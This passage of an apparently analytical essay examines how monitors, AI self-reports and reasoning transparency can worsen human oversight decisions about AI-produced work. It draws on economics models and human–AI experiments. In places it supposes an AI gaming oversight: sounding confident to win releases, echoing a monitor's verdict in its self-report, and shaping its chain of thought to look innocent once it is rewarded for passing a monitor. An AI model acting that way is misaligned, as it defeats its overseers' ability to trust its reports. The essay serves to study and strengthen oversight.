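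To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist combines two quantities:

$$\log(\text{reported odds})=b\,\log(\text{AI's multiplier})+d\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

The multiplier is the number by which, under Bayes' rule, the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For someone who updates correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the multiplier accounts for what she has already seen. In the version that fitted best, radiologists used the multiplier that would be right if their own reading and the AI's were independent, although both came from the same X-ray. Their *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so when that multiplier was nine, the prediction multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

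The radiologists made two mistakes: they gave the AI too little weight, and they ignored the overlap. The first alone could not have made them worse off, but the second could, because it sometimes moved their estimates in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the AI predicts a 30% probability of a condition, which is high compared with the average patient. If a radiologist's own reading of the X-ray would have led her to expect an even higher figure from the AI, the prediction is evidence against the condition, but she will treat it as evidence for the condition if she ignores the overlap.

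Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, the AI's prediction raised their average error by 0.042, compared with an average error of 0.22 across the whole experiment. In another 25.1%, the update that ignored the overlap was in the right direction and not too large, and their error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it was in the right direction but too large, and their error rose by 0.032. The fitted model gets the direction of all three effects right but understates their size, so it may leave out part of what the radiologists were doing.

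*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people give AI advice too little weight, still relying partly on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. These experiments may not apply directly to an overseer deciding whether to trust an AI's account of its own work. The radiologists had an AI with published accuracy figures and no stake in their decision.

### Reliance in other experiments

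People can also rely on an AI too much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes both over-reliance and under-reliance in the earlier literature and combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

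This result is sometimes a reason to let the AI decide alone, but it doesn't mean that the AI's information made people's decisions worse. Testing that requires comparing people's decisions with and without the AI, and people did better with it by 0.64 standard deviations. A harmful effect on average, or even no effect, as in the radiology experiment, therefore seems to be the exception.

People combined their judgement with the AI's most successfully when they were better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are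 also better at telling when to trust it. If so, overseers will find it hardest to judge an AI's reports on the work they understand least. People in the hotel experiment still did much better with the AI than without it, however.

An AI can also show how confident it is. An overseer who understands a confidence score should do at least as well with it as with a bare verdict, since the verdict usually contains no information that the score lacks. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The effect may depend on how people's own confidence responds. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues (not the group that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be honest), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's average confidence. Most of them were overconfident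 at the start, and their calibration got worse.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* found a benefit. In its experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first practised with feedback, then saw the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged new cells without the AI. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

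Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups, so this group mainly learned to make less extreme judgements and did not improve more than the others at recognising cancerous cells.

But a display that is good for teaching may be bad for making decisions. Suppose a monitor reports a 20% chance of a fault for a group of pieces, only 5% of which are faulty. In the release example, an overseer who took this figure literally would hold them all, although releasing them would earn her 7 per piece on average. If she knew that a reported 20% meant 5%, she would release them and lose nothing.

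### Whether the information is to blame

The harm in all these cases comes from people's false beliefs, not from the information, as a defender of Good's theorem could point out. An overseer who knew that the second monitor was a copy would have ignored it, so correcting her beliefs would remove the harm. But this doesn't settle whether to give her the source, because if her beliefs stay false, the copied monitor still leaves her 12.8 worse off per piece.

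She also can't protect herself by applying the theorem. She calculates that the second monitor is worth 2.5 per piece, so she will accept it and may even pay for it. The risk-averse overseer in Buchak's theory, by contrast, can refuse a signal because she can foresee what she will do with it. Either someone with better figures has to notice the problem, or she has to notice it from the results.

Automated monitors, like people, can misuse information. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors sometimes judged better when shown less information.

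### Measuring, training and withholding

The most direct remedy is to measure the source's error rates, which takes little work in the release example. Suppose the overseer tests a monitor on 20 pieces of work she knows are faulty, and relies on it only if it flags at least 12. A monitor that detects 80% of faults passes this test 99% of the time, while one that detects 28% passes 0.3% of the time. If a faulty release causes a loss of 500 and the monitor flags 10% of sound work, she needs it to detect more than 92.8% of faults. To be 95% confident that it does, she would have to test it on at least 41 faulty pieces and see it flag every one.

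She can also learn how reliable the selective monitor is from the work she releases. About 3 in 60 released pieces should be faulty if the monitor is as good as she thinks, and about 10 if its detection rate has fallen to 28%. This works only if faults come to light soon after release, and subtle sabotage may not.

Measuring each source separately doesn't reveal double counting, so the overseer has to run both monitors on the same pieces and count how many faults they both miss. Out of 100 faulty pieces, two independent monitors that each catch 80% of faults would both miss about 4, while a monitor and its copy would both miss about 20. She also has to repeat the tests after an update, even one that makes a source more accurate. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues showing that better AI predictions can make people and AI perform worse together by increasing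 over-reliance.

Even overseers who know how accurate a source is may misjudge it. Before the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave participants data on the AI's accuracy, told them that it used only the X-ray, showed them its output for 50 patients and required them to answer comprehension questions correctly. The participants still treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

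Practice with feedback may work better than instruction. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the performance of people working with an AI and that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

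| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| With explanations of the AI's output | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The difference is clearest when the AI also explained its output. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results, perhaps because people could not find out when a plausible explanation was wrong. However, the 95% intervals for both figures with feedback include zero, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that do so.

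Feedback also has limits as a way to train overseers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier studies in which feedback on outcomes did not improve people's calibration. This is compatible with Berger and colleagues' results, since a person can learn which source to trust without learning to state accurate probabilities. But Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps only when accurate and timely. An overseer of a system that rarely misbehaves would get few examples, so her training would probably have to include artificial faults.

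If an overseer's beliefs about a source can't be corrected, the remaining option is to withhold its signal from her. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each radiology case, given the AI's prediction. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, far more cases should go to radiologists with the AI's help.

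Withholding a source can also make an overseer's decisions worse. In the double-counting example, a developer may not know whether the second monitor is a copy of the first or fully independent. Hiding it reduces the overseer's loss by 12.8 per piece if it is a copy but increases it by 2.5 if it is independent, so the developer should hide it if the chance that it is a copy is above about 16%. A quick test on known faults would usually be better than guessing.

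The developer could also combine the sources before the overseer sees them. If it has measured how often the monitor and the self-report miss the same faults, it can replace both outputs with a single probability. In the radiology data, a statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. A single probability would keep the overseer from counting the shared reasoning twice, but she could still do so if she had read that reasoning herself.

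## Reports that replace the overseer's own checks

A report can make an overseer's decisions worse even when she has no false beliefs about it, such as mistaking a copied monitor for an independent one. In the earlier example, an overseer decided worse because she gave up infallible inspections once she had a monitor. Good's theorem allows this because it applies to her net payoff, which includes the effort she saves.

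### When an inspection stops being worth its cost

Suppose that in the release example an inspection costs 3, catches 95% of faults and raises no false alarms. If the overseer inspects all 1,000 pieces and releases those that pass, she releases 800 sound pieces and 10 faulty ones. Her payoff per piece is 7.5 before the cost of inspection and 4.5 after it. Holding everything would earn her 0, so she inspects.

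Now she also gets the selective monitor, which leaves 760 pieces unflagged, 40 of them faulty. Inspecting these would stop 38 faulty releases and save 1,900, or 2.5 per inspection. Inspecting the 240 flagged pieces would lead her to release 80 sound and 8 faulty ones that she would otherwise hold, for a net gain of 400, or about 1.7 per inspection. Both figures are below 3, so she stops inspecting and releases all the unflagged pieces.

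Her gross and net payoffs are now both 5.2. She is better off by 0.7 per piece, but her decisions are worth 2.3 less. Faulty releases rise from 10 to 40 per 1,000, and sound releases fall from 800 to 720. Both changes hurt people who use the released work, and they don't benefit from the effort she saves.

The size of the effect depends on what an inspection costs her.

| Cost of an inspection | What she inspects once she has the monitor | Gross payoff without the monitor | Gross payoff with it |
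|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | Everything | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.7 to 2.5 | Unflagged work | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | Nothing | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Above 7.5 | Nothing | 0 | 5.2 |

In the last row, the monitor greatly improves her decisions because she would not have inspected anything without it. An overseer whose AI agents write far more than she could read is probably in that position for most of their work. The danger is greatest where she still checks things herself and the monitor's reports are just enough to persuade her to stop.

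### A general criterion

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask when AI advice can make decisions worse by replacing the decision maker's own checks. In their model, the decision maker receives a free signal from an AI and updates by Bayes' rule. Before acting, she buys whatever further information gives her the highest net payoff. They judge the result by her gross payoff, which excludes the cost of that information, because organisations often evaluate decisions separately from the effort behind them and may not observe that effort.

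Suppose the overseer starts from some belief and then gathers the information that suits her best. Let *G* be her resulting gross payoff, before subtracting the effort of gathering information, as a function of that starting belief. If she first receives a signal, her expected gross payoff is the average of *G* over the posteriors the signal produces. If *G* is convex, this average is never below *G* at the prior, so no signal can make her decisions worse on average. If *G* is not convex, then for some prior there is a signal with only two possible outputs that makes them worse.

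With an inspection that costs 3, the function for the release example is

$$G(p)=\begin{cases}10-60p & \text{if } p<6.3\% \text{ (she releases)}\\ 10-12.5p & \text{if } 6.3\%\le p\le 56\% \text{ (she inspects)}\\ 0 & \text{if } p>56\% \text{ (she holds)}\end{cases}$$

where *p* is again the probability of a fault. The graph jumps up by 3 at 6.3%, where she starts to inspect, so it is not convex. Without the monitor she is at 20%, where *G* is 7.5. The monitor moves her to 5.3% in 76% of cases and to 67% in the rest. *G* is about 6.8 at the first of these and 0 at the second, which averages 5.2.

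The overseer's best payoff without inspections has a convex graph, and Good's theorem follows from that. The case with inspections differs because she chooses them to maximise her net payoff, whereas *G* measures a different quantity.

### Why two possible states are usually safe

Chen and colleagues prove that *G* is always convex in their model if the facts have only two possible states, whatever the actions and payoffs. The release example also has two states, sound and faulty, yet the monitor lowers the overseer's gross payoff. The theorem doesn't cover this example because it assumes the decision maker can buy any signal, however precise. Each signal's cost is the average amount by which it reduces her uncertainty. In their main examples, this cost is proportional to the mutual information between the signal and the facts.

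Suppose the overseer could buy information on those terms for 20 per nat. Without the monitor, she would do best to investigate each piece until the probability of a fault fell to 3.4%, and then release it, or rose to 41%, and then hold it. She would stop at the same two points from any starting belief between them. A flag raises the probability to 67%, so she holds the piece without investigating, and she is surer than her own investigation would have made her. With no flag, the probability is 5.3%, still between the two points, so she investigates a little further. She never acts on a less certain belief than she would have reached alone, and her gross payoff rises from 4.5 to 5.8.

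An inspection is all or nothing. It costs 3 and would move her estimate from 20% to either 1.2% or 100%. If a piece isn't flagged, her estimate is 5.3%, which is much less certain than 1.2%, but she can only become more certain by doing a full inspection.

A price that varied with her uncertainty would not restore the guarantee. If the inspection cost 3 at her prior and its price was proportional to mutual information, it would cost about 1.3 for an unflagged piece, which she would still inspect, and about 3.5 for a flagged piece, which she would hold without inspecting. Her gross payoff would be 7.1 instead of 7.5. The theorem therefore depends on her freedom to choose how much she learns. An overseer has something close to this freedom when she can read as much or as little of a log as she likes, but not when she must either commission an audit or do without it.

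### Three possible states

With three states, even that freedom isn't enough. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 30% chance of being low-risk, a 10% chance of being severely ill, and a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 1 for a low-risk patient, 3 for a severely ill one and −3 for one it harms, and no treatment is worth 0. Each nat of diagnostic information the doctor gathers reduces her payoff by 1. An AI then tells her, always correctly, whether the patient is severely ill.

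| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients she treats | 44% | 0% |
| Severe patients she treats | 86% | 100% |
| Patients she treats and harms, as a share of those at risk of harm | 1.4% | 0% |
| Gross payoff | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of her own diagnosis | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net payoff | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Once the AI has identified the severe cases, the doctor only has to separate the low-risk patients from those whom treatment would harm. That isn't worth a diagnosis, so she treats none of them. Severe patients gain, but low-risk patients lose three times as much, and the gross payoff falls by 17.6%.

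The same numbers fit an overseer of AI-written code. Suppose that 10% of pieces contain sabotage, 30% contain a minor bug and 60% are sound. Compared with releasing a piece, holding it is worth 3 if it contains sabotage, 1 if it contains a minor bug and −3 if it is sound. Without a monitor, the overseer reads enough of the code to stop 44% of the minor bugs. If she gets a perfect sabotage monitor, she stops reading and releases all the minor bugs, and her decisions become worse on average.

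Advice can also shift an overseer's attention without ending her checks. In a second example, Chen and colleagues have a decision maker sort cases into three high-stakes categories and a low-stakes routine category. Alone, she concentrates on telling the high-stakes categories apart. When the AI suggests that a case is probably routine, she usually files it as routine and looks less closely. The loss is small, about 0.6% of her gross payoff. They prove that this can't happen if a correct answer is worth the same in every category, or if there are only three categories in total.

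In all of these examples the decision maker herself gains. Chen and colleagues prove that she never loses if the cost of information is proportional to mutual information. But when they use a quadratic measure of uncertainty instead, they find a version of the treatment example in which AI advice lowers her gross payoff by 22.5% and her net payoff by 21.1%. Under Good's theorem, free information can't lower her expected payoff, since she could act as if she had never seen it. But the advice here isn't really free, because under the quadratic measure the same diagnostic test can cost her more once the advice has changed her belief. An inspection with a fixed price can't become more expensive in this way, so the result is less of a worry for most oversight.

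### More informative reports and worse decisions

A good enough report solves the problem, but a more informative report can still lead to worse decisions than a less informative one. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some signal lowers decision quality, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which quality first falls and then rises. They start with no information and provide the harmful signal in a growing share of cases. Once every case has that signal, they replace it with full disclosure in a growing share. In the treatment example, the doctor's gross payoff falls from 0.364 with no information to 0.300 with the harmful signal in every case, then rises to 0.6 when the AI reveals every patient's condition. It returns to 0.364 only when the AI reveals everything in about 21% of cases.

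Self-reports in the release example are a less artificial case than an AI that randomly tells its overseer either everything or very little. Suppose the AI never calls sound work faulty, the overseer knows what share of faults the AI admits, and an inspection again costs 3. A higher admission rate is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because anyone could imitate a lower rate by ignoring some admissions at random.

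| Faults the AI admits | What she does with work it calls sound | Faulty releases per 1,000 | Gross payoff | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Inspects it | 10 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Inspects it | 5 | 7.75 | 5.05 |
| 72% | Inspects it | 3 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 75% | Releases it | 50 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 95% | Releases it | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | Releases it | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Once the AI's admission rate reaches about 73%, the overseer stops inspecting, and faulty releases jump from 3 to more than 50 per 1,000. From there until the rate passes 95%, her decisions are worse than if the AI admitted nothing. Her net payoff still rises in every row of the table, so she would welcome each improvement in the AI's honesty.

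Reports that are easier to understand can have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues account for the effort of interpreting the AI's signal, they find cases in which making the signal easier to interpret leads to worse decisions. In one numerical example, the gross payoff is 3.71 if the signal is too hard to be worth interpreting and 3.47 if interpreting it takes no effort. Similarly, a clear summary of a long chain of thought could lead an overseer to skip a log she would otherwise have read.

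### The cost of keeping someone vigilant

With the selective monitor, the overseer would go back to inspecting unflagged work if she lost more than 60 on each faulty release, instead of 50, and faulty releases would fall from 40 to 2 per 1,000. That threshold would rise to 117 if the monitor detected 90% of faults, and to about 1,140 if it detected 99%, because she would have fewer faults to find in the unflagged work.

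This is a problem for employers, who have to create that stake through pay. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon set out the argument in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their research. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, an AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a worker who checks its output finds and corrects an error with probability *q*. The employer can't observe the worker's effort and bases pay only on whether the finished outputs are correct.

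A worker who passes everything on unread is still right with probability 1 − *p*. Checking raises that probability by only *pq*. If checking costs the worker *c* and each correct output earns a bonus *R*, the worker checks only if

$$R \ge \frac{c}{pq}$$

Suppose an inspection costs 3 and catches 95% of faults. The bonus must then be at least 16 when 20% of the work is faulty, 316 when 1% is, and 3,158 when 0.1% is. When faults are rare, the employer pays the bonus on almost every piece, because almost every piece is correct whether or not anyone checked it.

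More complicated schemes may be cheaper, but Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must still grow without limit as errors become rarer if pay depends only on correctness and never falls when more outputs are correct. The minimum they derive for such schemes grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*. The result covers spot checks against known answers and comparisons between workers.

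Rare faults also make inspections less valuable, so the employer may not want them. If 1% of work is faulty and each faulty release loses 50, an inspection saves less than 0.5, which isn't worth an effort of 3. The paradox matters when faults are rare and very harmful. If each one loses 1,000, an inspection saves 9.5 for the same effort, but the employer would have to pay a bonus of 316 per piece to get it, so a rational employer goes without. According to Wharton, firms may also delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment, where better AI raises what the employer must pay because it makes success more likely even if the worker shirks.

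The proof does not cover an employer who can pay for the faults a worker finds. When 1% of work is faulty, a reward of 316 for each confirmed fault would motivate the same inspections and cost the employer only 3 per piece on average. But the worker would earn the reward on only about one piece in 105, so a risk-averse worker would ask for more.

### How people respond to confident or accurate AI

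People seem to check less when an AI appears reliable. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, as in the radiology experiment, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on. People can therefore trust an AI too little and still let it replace some of their own work.

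*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with algorithmic recommendations. According to an account Collins quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with higher-quality AI did worse than those with lower-quality AI. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved with practice.

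This comparison was between two AIs, so it doesn't show that the better one made recruiters worse than they would have been without AI. It also can't show whether recruiters checked less because careful reading was no longer worth the effort or because they overestimated the AI. To help distinguish these explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest recording what people look up and test after they receive advice, as well as what they decide.

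The effect isn't specific to AI. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2023) notes that in economic models where people want to coordinate with one another, or to avoid doing the same thing, better public information commonly leads them to gather less of their own.

### Keeping the checks

The simplest remedy is to lower the cost of inspection. If an inspection cost the overseer 2 instead of 3, she would go back to inspecting unflagged work, and her gross payoff would rise from 5.2 to 7.1. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, which could include AI tools that help people audit other AI output.

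Another common proposal is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the report. This may reduce irrational over-reliance. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which over-reliance fell with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. But a rational overseer knows that the monitor's output is coming. She earns 5.2 if she writes down a quick guess and waits for it, but only 4.5 if she inspects first, because a flag on a piece that has passed inspection wouldn't change her decision. Changing the order therefore helps little unless somebody makes sure that she really inspects the piece before she records her judgement.

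Her employer or a regulator could instead require some inspections, or hide the monitor's output on some pieces so that she has a reason to inspect them. With inspections at 3 again, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Faulty releases per 1,000 | Gross payoff | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| Monitor, no required inspections | 40 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Monitor's output hidden on a random half of pieces | 25 | 6.35 | 4.85 |
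| Monitor, with inspection of a random half of unflagged pieces | 21 | 6.15 | 5.01 |
| Monitor, with inspection of all unflagged pieces | 2 | 7.10 | 4.82 |

Inspecting all unflagged work gives the fewest faulty releases and still leaves the overseer better off than she was without the monitor, although 80 fewer sound pieces go out. Random inspections catch faults only in proportion to the share of work inspected, so inspecting 10% of unflagged pieces would stop about 4 of the 40 faulty ones. Hiding the monitor's output needs no enforcement, because the overseer chooses to inspect the pieces for which it is hidden. Wharton professor Prasanna Tambe similarly suggests that firms periodically take AI tools away, though he wants to keep people's skills sharp.

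Firms can also stop having a person review everything. In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy for their fact-checking task was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. This policy is harder to recommend when the AI is reporting on its own work, since an AI that gains from releases also gains by sounding confident.

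An overseer who is required to inspect unflagged work can easily pretend to do so and go back to earning 5.2. Yin and colleagues propose planting faults. The employer makes the AI give wrong outputs on a random share of tasks whose correct answers the employer already knows, and pays the overseer a bonus only for correcting them. If 5% of pieces contain a planted fault and an inspection catches 95% of them, a bonus of about 63 makes an inspection worth 3 to the overseer. The employer then pays about 3 per piece on average, however rare the AI's own errors become.

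Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which items people label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in simulations with survey data and about 70% with protein data. But the simulations set workers' effort using the model's own formula, so the savings don't show how real people would respond. The method also works only if workers can't tell planted faults from real ones. Crude errors are easy to plant, but an overseer who learned to look for those could collect every bonus and still miss subtle sabotage.

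## When the AI or others respond to the overseer being informed

Good's theorem also assumes that nobody behaves differently because the overseer sees the signal. If the AI, its developer or an outsider does, the overseer can be worse off with a monitor than without it, even if she judges it correctly and makes every inspection she should.

Suppose the developer of the AI in the release example gains 1 from each release. It can spend 0.5 per piece to cut the share of faulty work from 20% to 5%, and the overseer can see whether it has done so. Without a monitor, she holds everything if 20% of the work is faulty and releases everything if 5% is, so the developer improves the work and she earns 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 per piece.

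Now the overseer gets the selective monitor, which detects 80% of faults and flags 10% of sound work. If the developer leaves the work as it is, she releases the 76% of pieces that have no flag. If it improves the work, she releases 86.5%. The developer would spend 0.5 per piece to gain 0.105, so it doesn't improve the work, and she earns 5.2 instead of 7.

The monitor hurts the overseer because it makes her threat to refuse work less credible. Without it, she was better off refusing work with a 20% fault rate, so the developer had to take the threat seriously. With it, refusing would lose her 5.2 per piece, and the developer knows that she won't do it. If she could commit to refusing all work until it improved, the developer would improve it and she would earn 8.05, more than she did without the monitor. She would also earn 8.05 if the developer didn't know about the monitor, so she loses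 only because the developer knows she has it.

### Threats that are hard to keep

Economists study this problem using a principal who relies on an agent's work. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that when information about the agent's performance becomes cheaper, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats. This weakens the agent's incentives, so cheaper information can be counterproductive.

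In an example with invented numbers, an overseer buys an AI system from a developer for a year and says she will drop the developer if the system fails. Half of all developers are competent. A competent developer's system succeeds 90% of the time if the developer takes care and 50% of the time if it doesn't. An incompetent developer's system succeeds 30% of the time either way. A second year's contract is worth 10 to the developer, and taking care costs it 3.

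If the overseer sees only whether the system succeeded, she wants to carry out her threat to replace the developer after a failure. This is because a developer whose system failed has only a 12.5% chance of being competent, while a new one has a 50% chance. A competent developer can therefore raise its chance of renewal from 50% to 90% by taking care, and it does so because the increase is worth 4 to it.

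Now suppose the overseer can also find out, for free, whether the developer is competent. If a competent developer's system fails, she would rather keep that developer than try a new one. The developer foresees this and stops taking care to prevent failures.

| | She sees only the result | She also learns who is competent |
|---|---|---|
| First-year systems that succeed | 60% | 40% |
| Second-year developers who are competent | 65% | 75% |
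| Second-year systems that succeed | 43% | 45% |
| Her total payoff if each success is worth 100 | 103 | 85 |

She chooses better developers for the second year, but this doesn't make up for the worse work in the first. (Nobody takes care in the second year, because no further contract depends on it.)

The overseer looks only if the information is worth its price. If she expects careful work, finding out about competence after a failure is worth only 1.25 to her. At any higher price she doesn't look, and her threat remains credible. She is therefore better off when the information costs slightly more than 1.25 than when it is free. In Crémer's framework, the promise she can't keep is a promise not to renegotiate.

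A company that runs AI agents might announce that it will withdraw any model that attacks an outside system, to give the teams that build models a strong reason to prevent attacks. If the company can then use detailed logs to trace an attack to an excusable cause, it may prefer to keep the model. The teams may come to expect this, which could weaken their reason to prevent attacks.

Cutting the flow of information between principal and agent can encourage honesty as well as effort. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), a later working paper, shows that doing so can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

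### Watching actions and watching results

In Crémer's paper, the agent works less hard. In Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the agent ignores its own evidence. Prat finds that information about the agent's action causes this, but information about the action's consequences does not.

Prat's main example can be restated for an AI that alone decides whether to release or block each piece of work. Half of the work is faulty, and each right decision is worth 1 to the overseer. The AI is equally likely to be able or less able, and neither it nor the overseer knows which. An able AI's evidence always indicates a fault when the work is faulty, but is a coin flip when the work is sound. A less able AI's evidence is always a coin flip. The AI gains only if the overseer thinks it is able, perhaps because the overseer would otherwise replace it.

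Suppose the AI follows its evidence and the overseer sees both what it did and how the work turned out. The probability she would then assign to the AI being able is as follows.

| | Work turns out faulty | Work turns out sound |
|---|---|---|
| AI blocked it | 67% | 50% |
| AI released it | 0% | 50% |

Blocking is never worse for the AI's reputation and is sometimes much better. An AI would therefore block a piece even if its evidence suggested the piece was sound, so it can't be following its evidence in equilibrium. In the equilibrium that remains, the AI makes the same choice every time. It is right half of the time, and the overseer learns nothing about its ability.

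Now suppose she learns only whether each decision was right. A right decision raises her estimate of the chance that the AI is able from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%. (Prat's paper gives 40% instead of 33%, but her beliefs would then not average 50%.) The AI now does best by being right as often as possible, so it follows its evidence and is right five eighths of the time. She gets better decisions and also learns something about the AI's ability.

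Prat also derives the exact condition under which a principal gains by committing not to observe actions, allowing for agents that randomise. Roughly, she gains if one kind of evidence is much better news about ability than the other, since every agent then wants to appear to have that kind. He contrasts this with Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that more information about an agent never hurts a principal who can base a contract on it. Prat's principal can't base a contract on the information, and instead forms an opinion of the agent after the fact and acts on it.

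A chain of thought is closer to an action than to a result. If developers discard models whose reasoning looks inept or suspicious, they favour models whose reasoning looks competent and innocent. Rewarding a model for passing a monitor has a similar effect. Hiding the reasoning from the graders used in training is a form of commitment to ignorance. People can still read the reasoning safely as long as the AI neither gains nor loses from what they find, but this promise is hard to keep after they find something alarming.

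An AI may also respond to what the overseer already believes. Prat describes a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast in which an agent has some idea of what the principal has observed and biases its report towards that. If an AI can see a monitor's verdict before it writes its self-report, it might repeat the verdict, and the overseer would then learn little more from the report. In the model, the principal can get honest reports by paying the agent the same whatever it reports, but then the agent makes as little effort as possible to find anything out.

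In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020), a principal watches a noisy measure of an agent's performance and decides when to end the relationship. The agent can secretly manipulate the measure, at some cost. Ekmekci and colleagues find that too much transparency can slow the principal's learning, because the agent's manipulation depends on how closely she watches. Terminations often follow a spike in expected performance, so a sudden run of good scores should give an overseer in her position little reassurance.

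### An adviser that harms the side it is trying to help

Outsiders, including people who want to attack the overseer's systems, can also respond to her being informed. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give two games in which a defender is worse off with a well-informed AI adviser, even though the adviser shares her goals exactly and makes no mistakes. They connect this to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that information can have negative value when people interact strategically.

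In one of the games, the adviser can speak to the defender privately. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and at the same time the attacker chooses attack L or R. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Defender | Attack L | Attack R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
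| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, the defender would guess wrong half the time, so she declines to guess, whichever attack she expects. The attacker then prefers R, and the defender gets 3. With the AI, she can always guess correctly, which earns her 1 more than declining against either attack. But the attacker knows she will guess and switches to L, which leaves her with 2. She gains 1 from the advice but loses 2 from the attacker's switch.

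Suppose that the AI commits in advance to say nothing useful. The defender declines to guess, the attacker chooses R, and the defender gets 3 again. A promise that the AI could break wouldn't work. If the attacker believed it and chose R, the AI, which always acts in the defender's interest, would tell her the state after all and raise her payoff from 3 to 4. The attacker can work this out. The defender would do best with an adviser that the attacker had never heard of, because she would then get 4.

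In the other game, the AI adviser can speak only in public, but it can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. After hearing from the AI, the attacker chooses one of three options.

| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so he makes a minor attack. The defender gets 2 whether she is strong or weak. With the AI, a strong defender can do better, because proof of her strength makes the attacker stay away. The AI therefore reveals that she is strong whenever it finds this out. But the attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that she is weak, and he responds with a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when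 weak, or −3.5 on average.

This is the unravelling argument from the section on checks and rewards, except that here it harms the side that has the evidence. If a developer published its security test results only when they were good, attackers would learn to look for months with no published results, because those would suggest that the results were bad.

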